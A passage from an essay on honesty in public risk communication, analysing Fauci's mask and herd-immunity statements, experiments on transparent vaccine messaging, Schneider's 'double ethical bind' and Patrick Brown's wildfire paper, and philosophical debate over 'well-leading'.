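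Stated probabilities also let readers check a communicator's record. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, writing in Scientific American in late February, called preparing for the virus one of the most altruistic things a person could do. In 2014 she had given a similar warning about Ebola and quoted a CDC projection of a million cases by the end of that year. There were about 30,000. Alexander does not count this as a failed prediction, because she had said only that the epidemic might be terrible and that people needed to prepare. That is fair to Tufekci, but the same reasoning would excuse someone who warned about every outbreak. If such a person attached "10%" to each warning, readers could check over the years whether roughly one in ten came true.

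### Scott Aaronson's two-minute reply

In *On "armchair epidemiology"*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist with a widely read blog, apologizes to a friend for failing to warn her about the coronavirus. On 4 February she emailed him to ask how much precaution the virus called for. He answered within two minutes that ordinary flu was a much greater risk for now, but that the virus was worth watching. At the end of March she wrote again to say that both her parents had caught it and that her father had gone to the emergency room.

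He says his reply was strictly correct, but he also gives the one he wishes he had sent. Mostly in capital letters, it tells her to get her parents somewhere safe, stock up on food and sell all her shares. He admits that he would never have sent it. He follows mainstream authorities on anything outside his own field, and he was afraid of people who sneer at alarmists and at technical types with opinions about everything. By the second half of February he accepted that millions might die and said so on Facebook, but he took a few more weeks to act as though he believed it.

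Fear of ridicule explains part of his story, but not the email. On 4 February he was hiding nothing from his friend. He had not thought about the virus until she asked, and he told her what he thought after two minutes. Like Brown's doctor with the half-remembered tweet, he sounded better informed than he was. The message he wishes he had sent would have been a poor correction, because it claimed more certainty than anyone could justify in early February. One of his readers suggested he could have said that he did not know and that she should ask a doctor.

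Other readers described the same pressure. One suggested at a faculty lunch in mid-February that it might be wise to cancel a large physics conference. Several colleagues laughed, and the head of department accused the reader of "fear-mongering". Another asked friends on 9 March to guess how many Americans would die of the virus that year. He reasoned that everyone would catch it and 1% would die, which gave three million. This sounded crazy to him, so he wrote down 30,000 and told his friends he was chickening out. About 350,000 Americans died, which was more than ten times the number he wrote down and about a tenth of his original estimate.

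### When amateurs publish their hunches

The most serious objection to the critics' proposal is that many of the sincere opinions public figures shared during the pandemic did harm. Some commentators expected warm weather to end the pandemic, some refused masks because they thought one person's mask made little difference, and some took ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, believing it would prevent infection. They told the public what they believed and acted on it, as the strong form of the duty requires. Piper's hunch looks like an argument for disclosure because it turned out to be right.

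David Karger made a similar complaint beneath Aaronson's post. Aaronson had listed outsiders who were right about the virus early on, among them Bill Gates and the economist Robin Hanson, and concluded that people should trust them more. Karger asked how many equally unorthodox people had been wrong, since someone's random guess will always come true. Aaronson replied that those who had been wrong should lose credit, and that those who had been right for good reasons and on several related questions deserved more credit than those who had been right once. His reply is sensible but does not answer Karger's question, because nobody had counted the failures. The people Aaronson praised included several medical experts, so his quarrel was largely with the agencies in charge and less with expertise.

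Gregory Lewis, a British doctor who has also worked on biosecurity, made a general case against amateur judgement in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argued that non-experts should usually adopt the view of the experts as a group, because they have no good reason to think their own reasoning more reliable. They can still acknowledge their own impressions. Lewis distinguishes how a question looks "by my lights" from what a person believes all things considered, after giving other people's judgement its due weight.

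A journalist following this rule in February 2020 would have had trouble finding the consensus. Schaffner thought the risk trivial, while other specialists had warned since January that the outbreak would be huge. The psychologist David DeSteno advised readers of the *New York Times* to trust the experts rather than think harder themselves, which was little help to anyone who could not tell which experts he meant. Forecasts were the nearest thing to a pooled opinion. The superforecasters' 3% was one, but it concerned a single threshold a month away, which the virus could have missed and still caused a pandemic by summer. When *Seeing the Smoke* came out at the end of February, one of its readers reported that Metaculus gave a 19% chance of the virus spreading to billions of people. In the household example, that makes the supplies worth $380, so an amateur who distrusted her own judgment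 and used that number would still have bought them.

Alexander suspects that the successful outsiders put the odds no higher than the epidemiologists did, but reacted to them more sensibly. He offers no evidence of what their estimates were. If he is right, though, most of the conflict between candour and modesty disappears in Piper's case, because she could defer to experts about the odds and still tell readers that the odds justified a trip to the supermarket.

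The ivermectin enthusiasts cannot use this defence, because they were contradicting the experts about a matter of fact. Their advice was also much more dangerous if wrong, since people who follow a bad tip about a drug may decide they don't need a vaccine, while a family that follows a bad tip to buy rice wastes $100 at most. A writer therefore needs much better evidence to tell readers to drop a precaution than to tell them to add a cheap one. Piper seems to have made a similar distinction. When the podcast asked her in 2021 about possible treatments, including ivermectin, she recommended the Together Trial, which was testing them on patients. In 2022 its researchers reported that ivermectin had not reduced hospital admissions.

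The commentators who expected summer to end the pandemic would have done less damage if they had given a probability and a reason. Readers are more likely to stay cautious after reading "Colds are seasonal, so I'd put it at one in three" than after reading "it will be gone by April". Candid commentators would have included their doubts, but some were sincerely certain, and readers cannot tell from the text who has checked. Alexander's post of 2 March opened by warning that his confidence was very weak, that some of what followed was almost certainly wrong, and that readers should not let it overrule government agencies or their own common sense. He then told them to buy food but not generators, because the electricity had stayed on in Wuhan.

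Even inexpensive precautions can harm other people. If millions of households buy a month's food on the same afternoon, later shoppers find empty shelves, so some readers thought stockpiling was selfish. MIT Technology Review answered that people with supplies at home can reduce their contact with others, which lowers their own chances of infection. Buying gradually in early February would have strained the shops less than a rush in March, which is another reason to have told readers sooner. Masks were a harder case, because hospitals needed them too and health agencies were telling the public not to wear them.

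## Health officials on masks, herd immunity and vaccines

In April 2020, after weeks of advising the public not to wear masks, American health agencies began recommending them. Many people concluded that officials had known all along that masks worked and had lied so that hospitals would not run out of them. This charge is more serious than the complaint that Kelsey Piper was slow to publish her worries, because nobody accuses her of writing something she believed to be false.

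### The advice against masks

When Scott Alexander reviewed the evidence on masks that spring, he expected to find that the CDC had made up its doubts about them to protect supplies. He concluded on Slate Star Codex that masks probably helped, but that the CDC had not made up its doubts, because it had been giving the same advice for about ten years, including about swine flu and SARS, an earlier coronavirus.

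His explanation is that doctors distrust any treatment without good randomized trials behind it. They have reason to, since observational studies once suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts, and later trials found it increased the risk of heart disease. But this distrust can go too far. In 2003 the British Medical Journal published a joke article pointing out that no randomized trial had ever shown parachutes to be useful. Alexander thinks much the same reasoning produced the advice on masks. There were only a few mediocre trials, of slightly different things, and "not proven to work" turned into "doesn't work".

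If Alexander is right, the officials were sincere but their advice was still misleading. Someone who hears a health agency say that masks don't work will assume that researchers tested them properly and found no benefit. After reading the same studies, Alexander estimated the chance that masks worked at perhaps 80%.

On Semafor's media podcast *Mixed Signals* in 2024, the journalist Ben Smith asked Anthony Fauci about officials' advice on masks. Fauci, who ran the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases from 1984 to 2022, was the best-known official in the US response to the pandemic. He first said that knowledge had been changing from week to week and that the public mistook revised advice for flip-flopping. Smith then asked why officials had not simply said that masks might help but that nurses and doctors needed them more. Fauci agreed that this would have been better than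 telling people definitively, "You don't need to wear a mask."

Ten years of consistent advice is good evidence that officials did not invent their doubts about masks in 2020. It does not show how much the shortage influenced how firmly they expressed those doubts, and neither does Fauci's concession. If some officials thought masks might well help and left this out to discourage people from buying them, their advice was a half-truth. Showing that they lied would require evidence that they believed masks worked while saying the opposite, and neither Alexander's history nor Fauci's answer provides any.

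Officials also had an honest argument for keeping masks in hospitals. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mask halves the risk of infection and that the chance of catching the virus in a month is 10% for a nurse and 0.1% for a shopper. Masks for 100 nurses would prevent five infections a month, while masks for 100 shoppers would prevent one every 20 months. Officials could have explained this and asked the public to leave the masks to the nurses. Some shoppers would have bought them anyway, which is the most plausible reason for preferring the blunter message.

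### Fauci's herd-immunity figures

A population reaches *herd immunity* when so many people are immune that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and outbreaks shrink. In the simplest model, the share who must be immune depends only on R0, the number of people a carrier would infect if nobody were immune:

threshold = 1 − 1/R0

Early data from China and Italy suggested an R0 of about 3, which gives a herd immunity threshold of two-thirds. Epidemiologists therefore usually put the threshold at 60% to 70%. An R0 of 5 would raise it to 80%, and an R0 of 10 to 90%.

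Fauci used the 60% to 70% range in the first months of the pandemic. *How much herd immunity is enough?* (2020), published in The New York Times on 24 December, traced what he said afterwards. Around late November he began saying "70, 75%" on television. Governing (2020) quotes him on 15 December as saying that 75% to 85% of people would have to get vaccinated, and he told CNBC much the same that week. At an online event covered by the Harvard Gazette (2020), he described a return to near normal by the end of 2021 if 75% or 80% of Americans were vaccinated.

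The day after the CNBC interview, Fauci told the Times that he had been deliberately raising his estimate of the herd immunity threshold, partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear what he really thought. When polls suggested that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, he had said 70% to 75%. When newer surveys put the share at 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit," and went to 80% and 85%. He stressed that nobody knew the true figure, but he thought it was between 70% and 90%. He would not say 90% because he doubted that enough people would accept a vaccine and did not want to discourage them.

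There were real scientific reasons to raise the estimate. Researchers had undercounted the first wave of cases in Wuhan, and it took them about two months to be sure that many people without symptoms were spreading the virus. They had also learned how much of the spread came from events where one person infected dozens, and more transmissible variants were appearing. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, agreed that the herd immunity threshold could be 85% or higher, but called this a "guesstimate". An epidemiologist who followed the evidence and ignored the polls might have raised the estimate by a similar amount over the year.

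Fauci's critics object to the part of his herd immunity estimate that came from polls. The economist David Friedman, in *Fauci, Lying, Greyhound Racing, and Trump*, points out that surveys of willingness to be vaccinated may help an official predict how people will react to a number, but are not evidence about the actual threshold.

Whether Fauci lied depends on what he was asserting when he said "70, 75%". Viewers would have taken this as his best estimate. If his best estimate was already higher, he misstated his belief, and he lied if he expected viewers to accept the figure. The Times reported that he believed the threshold might be close to 90%, but he also thought 70% was possible, so the report doesn't settle what his best estimate was. On a more generous reading, he had no single best estimate and chose the end of an honest range that he thought would do the most good. That is closest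 to a palter, because he offered a defensible number to make the goal look nearer than he thought it probably was. Either way, he misled viewers about what he believed, and many of them about how long the pandemic might last.

An engineer responsible for the dam in the columnist's town could do the same. Suppose she thinks the reservoir must fall by seven to nine metres before the dam is safe, which means rationing water. She announces seven metres while most households object to rationing, and eight once a survey finds them more cooperative. Residents who learned this would want her actual range, and would wonder which of her other numbers depended on surveys.

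Fauci disclosed what he had done within about a month, while MacAskill took seven years to describe the gaps in *Doing Good Better*. But Fauci told one newspaper, and people who heard the lower figure on television may never have read his explanation.

### Reasons for shaping an estimate, and reasons against

Vaccination is partly a public good. It protects the person vaccinated and helps protect everyone else, which the Los Angeles Times' *Can COVID-19 vaccines get us to herd immunity?* (2020) likens to draping a "fire blanket" over them. People who consider only their own risk may not bother, especially if they are young and healthy, and they are even less likely to if herd immunity looks impossible. Several polls in December 2020 found that about 20% of Americans would refuse any vaccine, which made a 90% threshold sound out of reach. If hearing that threshold had led some of the others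 to give up on vaccination, more people would have died, including people who had never heard of herd immunity.

A rush to buy masks causes shortages, as a rush to buy food does, but hospitals run short too. Officials may also fear that people will panic and do harmful things such as crowding into shops. Fauci told Semafor that the public craves firm answers, and that the CDC got into trouble for telling people what they "could" do when they wanted to know what they should do.

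Officials can also argue that they had no established fact to hide about herd immunity, because every available figure was a guess. On this view, someone who has to choose among guesses might as well choose one that saves lives.

This last argument is weak. Fauci could have stated the whole range, as he eventually did, or declined to give a number, as other officials had. The CDC's website said that experts did not know the threshold. Katherine O'Brien, the World Health Organization's director of immunization, told the Times that 60% to 70% now seemed too low to her and that officials should say they didn't know the right figure.

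He also had a true and encouraging message available. Lipsitch pointed out in the same article that vaccinating nearly everyone at high risk would make the disease much milder long before transmission stopped. Fauci came round to something similar in May 2021, when he said that officials had stopped using "herd immunity" in the classic sense because people thought infections would not fall until the country reached some "mystical" level. The Daily Beast's *Dr. Fauci Shouldn’t Have Publicly Dismissed Herd Immunity* quotes this and suggests that it was perhaps too nuanced. Health officials can expect complaints even when they are frank.

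Another objection is that shaping an estimate is paternalistic, because it interferes with people's choices for their own good. Americans were using the threshold to guess when ordinary life would resume, and someone deciding whether to book a July wedding or keep a failing restaurant open needed Fauci's real view more than encouragement. The objection is especially strong for medical decisions. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that some countries treat vaccination as an individual choice that requires informed consent. Discouraging shoppers from buying masks was less clearly paternalistic, because the main beneficiaries were nurses and their patients. Governments can ration scarce goods for other people's benefit, but they can do it openly, by limiting sales or buying up stock.

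Officials who shade a figure also risk losing the trust they will need next time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that frankness would lower vaccination by two percentage points now, and that discovery of a shaded figure would lower it by five points in the next campaign. If the two campaigns matter equally, shading helps on balance only if the chance of discovery is below 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. An official who thinks the present emergency is far worse than the next will accept a higher risk. But journalists compare what a prominent official says from one month to the next, so discovery is likely, and Fauci made it certain by explaining himself to the Times.

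### What frankness costs at first

Researchers have tried to measure both sides of this trade-off, mostly by showing people different messages about vaccines and asking what they would do. The largest of these studies, *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021), presented a hypothetical vaccine, described either openly or vaguely, to representative samples totalling more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. An open description might admit that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine, while a vague one might call it "sufficiently effective" with "acceptable" side effects.

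According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities, while vague reassurance lowered both and encouraged conspiracy theories. Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argues there that people who hesitate because of a disclosed drawback have a reason that officials can answer. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, describe openly admitting drawbacks as barely more damaging to willingness than vague reassurance, so officials gain very little by avoiding the subject.

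Fauci's position was closer to admitting that a number is uncertain than to being open about a known drawback. In December 2020 Stedtnitz and colleagues told 2,165 UK adults about a hypothetical vaccine. Some read a single estimate of its effectiveness or of the risk of serious side effects. Others also saw the range within which the true figure probably lay, with or without an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. The ranges did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. The only negative effect was that people who read the explained range for side effects rated the vaccine slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. However, the sample was unusually keen on vaccination, and more doubtful people might have reacted worse.

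*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared messages designed to persuade with messages designed to inform. The first experiment recruited 2,928 unvaccinated UK adults in April 2021. The persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service website, called the vaccines safe and effective and encouraged people to have one. The balanced text reported the results of a typical trial and how often side effects occurred, stated that nobody knew how long immunity would last, and corrected some common myths.

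On a seven-point scale, readers rated the persuasive text 5.28 for trustworthiness and the balanced text 5.39. The difference was not statistically significant, and the groups were equally willing to be vaccinated. But people who were initially doubtful about the vaccines trusted the balanced text more, and it made them less angry. The most enthusiastic 14% found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. An official trying to win over people who refuse vaccines should care more about the doubters' reaction.

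Kerr and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 1,034 people, using texts about a proposed nuclear power station. This time readers rated the balanced text significantly more trustworthy than the persuasive one, at 4.92 against 4.70, though the difference was small, about 0.17 standard deviations. But readers of the persuasive text were more supportive of building the plant. A government that only wanted the plant built might therefore prefer the persuasive text, despite the slight loss of trust.

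### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

Most of these comparisons don't test how people react when an announced figure turns out to be wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020, they asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Everyone then read that a week had passed and that the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40%.

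The two announcements were equally persuasive at first. After the bad news, willingness to be vaccinated and trust in the representative fell in both groups, but each fell 0.34 standard deviations further among people who had heard the confident version, a difference researchers usually regard as small to moderate. At the end, trust was clearly lower in the confident group, but the remaining difference in willingness (0.20 standard deviations) was not statistically significant. The cautious announcement was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range, yet it still led to smaller drops in trust and willingness. The announcements differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the wording helped.

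Stedtnitz and colleagues isolated the effect of giving a range more cleanly. In the second stage of their experiment, participants learned that the vaccine had performed at the worst end of the range. Those who had seen a range for its effectiveness were now more willing to have it than those who had seen only the single, over-optimistic figure. They were also more likely to say the result was about what they had expected. The pattern for side effects was similar but not quite statistically significant, perhaps because a rise from 2 to 6 cases in 10,000 seemed small to people.

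These results favour candour, but the first experiment simulated a week in a few minutes. Participants had no time to forget the announcement, hear conflicting accounts or see the official repeatedly change position. They reported what they would do about an imaginary vaccine, and many people who intend to be vaccinated never make the appointment. Kerr and colleagues did not tell readers who had written the texts, although much of the anger about masks and herd immunity concerned particular officials. None of these experiments tested what Fauci did, which was to adjust a figure for its effect and then say so. If people forgive an honest mistake about effectiveness more easily than a deliberate adjustment, as they might, the experiments understate the harm done by shading the truth.

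Surveys taken during the real pandemic avoid some of these problems but have others. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* covers 763 people who were hesitant about the Covid vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, 61% felt that key information was missing, including harms and uncertainties, and 91% complained that the communication was incomprehensible. People who already distrust vaccines may blame officials for doubts they acquired elsewhere. The participants also found a message giving only the vaccine's relative benefit as trustworthy as a fully transparent one, so their complaints may not show what would have reassured them.

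A 2026 review, *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust*, concludes that messages which acknowledge uncertainty, treat people's worries with respect and involve trusted local figures appear to work better than only correcting false beliefs. It argues that health authorities may have to rebuild trust before accurate information has much effect. This is plausible, but the recommended approach combines several things, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit comes from honesty about uncertainty and how much from the trusted local figures.

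### Uncertainty that the evidence does not support

Officials can also mislead people by expressing too much doubt. In 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism, which had stated that there was no link. The new version said that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), published in Science, reports an experiment in which some of 2,989 American adults saw the old wording, others saw the new wording, and a control group saw neither.

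The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) found that people who read the new version judged vaccines riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated, trusted the CDC less and were more inclined towards conspiracy theories. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which admitting uncertainty protected trust, because nobody knew precisely how effective the first Covid vaccines would be, whereas research on vaccines and autism is fairly clear-cut.

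The new sentence is hard to call false, since no number of studies can rule out every tiny effect. But it misleads because readers assume, as Grice described, that what they are told is relevant, so they suppose a health agency would mention the possibility only if it had some reason to suspect a link. If officials chose the sentence for that effect, they were paltering. By the reasonable-reader test, the sentence would mislead even if they had no such aim.

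The study's leader, Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna, recommends that officials who communicate uncertainty also explain the overall state of the research and tell people clearly what to do, LISAvienna reports. Fauci could have done this in November 2020 by saying that the herd immunity threshold was probably between 70% and 90%, that nobody knew exactly, that infections would fall well before the country reached it, and that people should get vaccinated as soon as they could.

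## Climate scientists who leave out complications

Anthony Fauci admitted in 2020 that he had adjusted a herd-immunity figure partly to suit public opinion. The American climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a similar temptation in the late 1980s, and his opponents have often quoted him as if he had advised scientists to give in to it.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

In the summer of 1988, heat, drought and fires in the United States made the greenhouse effect headline news. Schneider had long argued that rising carbon dioxide could change the climate drastically, but he knew that one hot summer could not prove it. The drought of May and June came from a shift in the jet stream that sent storms north into Canada. Television reports mostly skipped such complications. In an editorial for fellow scientists, *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, he worried that if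 the next summer was cold and wet, scientists would lose the public's attention and some of their credibility.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider said climate scientists face a "double ethical bind". The scientific method obliges them to state their doubts, but most of them also want to prevent harm, which means reaching the public through the media. A twenty-second television spot might reach 50 million people, but it leaves no time for caveats.

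Schneider looked for metaphors that could convey the doubt along with the warning, and he used dice most often. In a simplified version, a single die has 120 faces, each standing for a kind of summer, and the greenhouse effect replaces some of the cold faces with hot ones. If 12 faces start out very hot and warming adds 12 more, the chance of a very hot summer doubles from 10% to 20%. But someone who sees one very hot summer still can't tell from that alone whether the die is loaded.

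The climate scientist Stephen Schneider told Discover magazine in 1989 that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including every doubt. But they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, he said, and for that they need public support and media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, along with dramatic statements and little mention of doubts. He said no formula could solve the problem, and each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest". He added, "I hope that means being both."

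In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon, who argued that the environment was getting better, quoted Schneider in the newsletter of the American Physical Society. The quotation began with words Schneider had never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", and continued with his actual words. Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue had gone to print. Replying in the newsletter, Schneider complained that even the corrected quotation misrepresented him. He wrote that people who used the passage against him almost always left out its last sentence and the words "double ethical bind".

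The invented words were false. The shortened quotation is a half-truth, because Schneider said everything in it, but without the ending his description of what the media demand sounds like advice. Even the full passage is a little uncomfortable, because someone who has to balance honesty against effectiveness may give up some honesty, and Schneider could only hope that nobody would need to. But readers who see the whole passage can judge this for themselves.

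Besides metaphors, he recommended that scientists publish at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. This helps only people who look for them. The dice metaphor is a better solution because anyone who remembers the warning also remembers the uncertainty.

### Patrick Brown's wildfire paper

On 30 August 2023 the journal Nature published *Climate warming increases extreme daily wildfire growth risk in California*, by Patrick Brown and seven co-authors. Brown works at the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think-tank that promotes technological solutions to environmental problems. According to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2023), the team trained a machine-learning model on records of fires between 2003 and 2020 to estimate how temperature and dryness affect the chance of a fire growing by more than 10,000 acres in a day. They then estimated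 how the same fires would have behaved in the cooler pre-industrial climate, with wind, rainfall and absolute humidity unchanged.

Brown and his colleagues concluded that warming had made days of extreme wildfire growth 25% more frequent on average. That means about one in five of those days would not have happened without the warming, all else being equal. The effect ranged from no change for some fires to an increase of more than 400% for others, because warming matters most where conditions are almost dry enough for explosive growth. Brown compared this to basketball, where a couple of extra inches make the most difference to a player who can nearly dunk.

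Six days later he published an essay, *I Left Out the Full Truth to Get My Climate Change Paper Published*, on the news site The Free Press. He wrote that he had studied warming alone because including other causes would "dilute the story" that Nature and its rival Science want to tell. Poor forest management and the growing number of people who start fires can matter at least as much as warming. He had also measured warming since the industrial revolution, although changes within living memory would be more useful to people planning for fires. He had looked at the risk of extreme days because that kind of measure usually produces bigger numbers than something like the extra area burned.

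An invented example supports this last claim. Suppose men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, and every man grows by 1.4 cm. This change raises the average by only 0.8%, but it raises the share of men taller than 189 cm from 2.3% to 3.6%, an increase of more than half. There can be good reasons to report the larger increase, as there were in Brown's case, because fires that grow explosively can destroy whole towns. The 2018 Camp Fire, which burned down Paradise, California, grew by 10,000 acres in 90 minutes.

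Brown said the paper improved understanding of how warming affects fires but was less useful than it could have been. When he began the research, he was a new assistant professor who needed prestigious publications, and journals had rejected his earlier attempts to depart from the formula.

Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that Brown's actions reflected "poor research practices". She denied that the journal had a preferred narrative and pointed to papers that did not fit the one he described, including one that attributed the decline of the Amazon's carbon sink mainly to weaker law enforcement. She added that the absence of other variables had come up in peer review and that Brown and his co-authors had argued against including them.

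### What the reviewers asked for

Nature published the reviewers' comments with the paper, so outsiders could check her account. Two of the three reviewers declined to recommend the first version. One listed influences on fire growth that the study did not directly account for, including vegetation, the ways fires start and firefighting. The other objected that the projections changed only the temperature, although humidity mattered too. The authors agreed that many other things mattered, such as forest management, but said that accounting for them all at once was "very difficult". They wrote that this was "precisely why" they had chosen a "much cleaner but more narrow question", the effect of warming alone.

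Bob Ward, writing for the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, took this exchange as proof that Brown's claims were false, since the authors had persuaded the journal to accept the narrow scope. Brown replied in The Breakthrough Institute's *Correcting the Record Regarding My Essay in The Free Press*, going through the reviewers' comments one by one. They had mentioned ignition once and fuel six times. Each time, he argued, they were asking whether the model could measure the effect of warming accurately, and nobody had asked him to predict how the other causes would change.

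Brown seems to be right about what the reviewers meant. A reviewer who worries that firefighting may distort an estimate of warming's effect isn't asking for a study of firefighting. Brown said he had tailored the paper before submitting it. He never said, as Ward implied he had, that the journal forced him to change anything. But the reviewers' comments can't show what Nature would have done with a broader paper, because he never submitted one. He wrote in his essay that he "knew" not to try to measure the other causes, but he later conceded that he couldn't be certain the journal would have rejected a paper that did.

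He offered other evidence in a 2024 letter to The Chronicle of Higher Education. An earlier analysis had put the benefit of limiting warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C at about $40 trillion. When he included the costs of cutting emissions, he calculated a loss of about $40 trillion, and Nature rejected his paper. He also found that none of the 50 most cited climate papers in Nature and Science focused on the risks of overly strict energy policies. One rejection proves little, since such journals reject most submissions, and his count doesn't show how many papers on those risks were submitted.

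The comments do raise a problem about Brown's reasons. The authors told the reviewers that they had chosen the narrow question because the alternative was so difficult, while the essay said that it also made a better story. Both reasons can be true, and Brown later said that the chance of publication was part of his reason. He regards the reply to the reviewers as a defence of using temperature to represent climate change as a whole. Even so, it gave them only the respectable part of his reasons for framing the study that way.

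### Was the narrow scope disclosed?

David Rettinger, a psychologist who specializes in academic integrity, told the Los Angeles Times (2023, *A climate scientist wanted to start a debate in academia*) that every study leaves something out, and that the question is whether a reasonable reader would know that the authors had done so deliberately and systematically. Daniele Fanelli, who studies scientific misconduct, thought the paper passed this test because any climate scientist could understand what it covered. Brown agreed that the caveats were "all right there in broad daylight".

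The paper therefore gave its intended readers no false belief about what it had measured. But it left out that Brown had chosen the measure partly for its large numbers, which worried Fanelli more. Scientists expect each other to choose questions that journals will publish, but they have less reason to expect an author to prefer a measure because it is impressive. Brown could have addressed this by also reporting a more ordinary measure.

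His essay does worse on the same test. Its title says he left out the full truth, but the essay never mentions that the paper named the other causes and said it held them constant. People who read only the essay would naturally think he had hidden something.

Brown's wider complaint was that studies like his lead the public to overestimate how much warming matters compared with everything else. Two news reports published before his essay support this only in part. Agence France-Presse's *Climate change boosts risk of extreme wildfires 25%* (2023) left California out of its headline and linked the study to recent disasters in Canada, Greece and Hawaii, although the researchers had studied none of them. Further down, it quoted Brown saying that clearing flammable vegetation could, under most conditions, "completely negate the impact of climate change". Michigan Public's *Climate change makes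 wildfires in California more explosive* (2023), a report by the broadcaster NPR, named the state in its headline, discussed wind, housing and land use, and noted that people start more than 80% of American fires. Both reports therefore included things the paper had left out, partly because Brown told the reporters about them.

The coverage of his essay was less careful. Ward quotes a Daily Mail headline in which a scientist says he blamed wildfires "solely on global warming just to get published", but neither the paper nor the essay said that warming was the only cause.

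### Stephen John's case against openness

The atmospheric scientist Neil Lareau predicted that the episode would feed climate denial for decades. The philosopher Stephen John had already used climate science to argue that openness can do this kind of damage. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open or honest.

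John argues that people who learn from experts they cannot check make two assumptions. They assume that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists to assert only what meets scientific standards, and that they themselves should accept claims that meet those standards. John thinks most climate sceptics accept the standards but doubt the institutions. But many people judge the institutions by a "folk philosophy of science", a mistaken picture of how good scientists behave. For example, they may think that scientists should never be dogmatic, when a new theory may need stubborn defenders until someone can gather the evidence for it. Kovaka (2019), in *Climate change denial and beliefs about science*, similarly argues that misconceptions about scientific inquiry explain why some people say they are on the side of science but reject what most climate scientists accept.

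Openness can lead people to distrust sound research. In 2009 someone leaked emails between climate scientists, one of whom mentioned using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The emails looked damning, but Moore (2018) notes in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that on closer inspection they contained no evidence of anything like corruption or fraud.

John's objection to sincerity concerns the scientist's role. A geologist who is privately a creationist speaks properly when she reports established findings about the distant past. In *Scientific deceit* (2018), he adds the reverse case of a climate scientist who believes, based on unreviewed evidence, that warming will be worse than feared. John thinks she would be wrong to say so as a scientist. Advocates of candour would want her to say it and explain that it is her own unreviewed opinion. That would satisfy much of John's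 concern if her audience remembers that caveat.

John's most provocative argument is his case against honesty. He argues that policymakers may do nothing if they hear only hedged estimates. He imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking, because nobody would come for one. The villagers learn something true, that the sheep are in danger, and act on it. John calls this "well-leading", the benevolent opposite of misleading. He concedes that honesty should be the default, and he forbids *wishful speaking*, making a poorly supported claim because of the benefits of people believing it.

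### Figdor's reply

Carrie Figdor, a philosopher and former news journalist, defends all three virtues. In *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023), she argues that John's model omits a step. People also have to rank scientific institutions above the others competing for their belief, such as television channels, companies and social media. Scientists once held that position almost automatically. Now that they have to earn it, openness is a way to show the public respect. She cites as an example the *New York Times*, which has added notes on how it verifies war reports and why it withholds a source's name.

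She thinks honesty can be effective too, because a reporter can frame a story well without claiming more certainty than her sources have. Her best argument is that the shepherd uses the villagers' beliefs as a means to his own end, which is John's objection to wishful speaking. Moore adds the practical difficulty that a speaker cannot admit to well-leading without ruining it. Well-leading also depends on trust that the audience may not have, so it is least useful with the sceptics who worried John.

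Her argument from journalism is weaker. She reasons that an account of science communication must fit how science journalists reliably work, but journalists could share a norm that does harm. She also doesn't show that the newspaper's notes made anyone trust it more. Some research, including *Lying increases trust in science*, suggests that openness about bad news lowers trust, though the vaccine experiments had more mixed results.

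Brown's case partly supports each view. John would expect people with a naive picture of science to be shocked that a researcher chose his question with a journal in mind, and some newspapers did treat this as a scandal. But openness also helped to repair the damage, because Nature had published the reviewers' comments and Carbon Brief could compare them with the essay within days. Moore argues more generally that people rarely judge experts alone and rely on others, such as journalists and public inquiries, to examine the evidence for them. Nobody measured how the essay or the factcheck affected public trust, so their overall effect is a guess.

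John is also less lenient towards researchers than his attack on honesty suggests. In *Scientific deceit* he discusses 96 studies of the antidepressant sertraline. All 55 that its manufacturer controlled were favourable, while the other 41 were mixed. Industry-sponsored papers usually meet scientific standards, so a body of research can mislead even if each paper is sound. John worries too about researchers who choose a method, such as a species of rat, for the result they hope to get, and he extends wishful speaking to cover such choices. By his own account, Brown chose the measure behind his 25% claim in much this way, though the claim was not poorly supported. NPR's report came closer to what Figdor recommends, because it was simple and vivid and still told listeners about the other causes.

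### Must academics believe what they publish?

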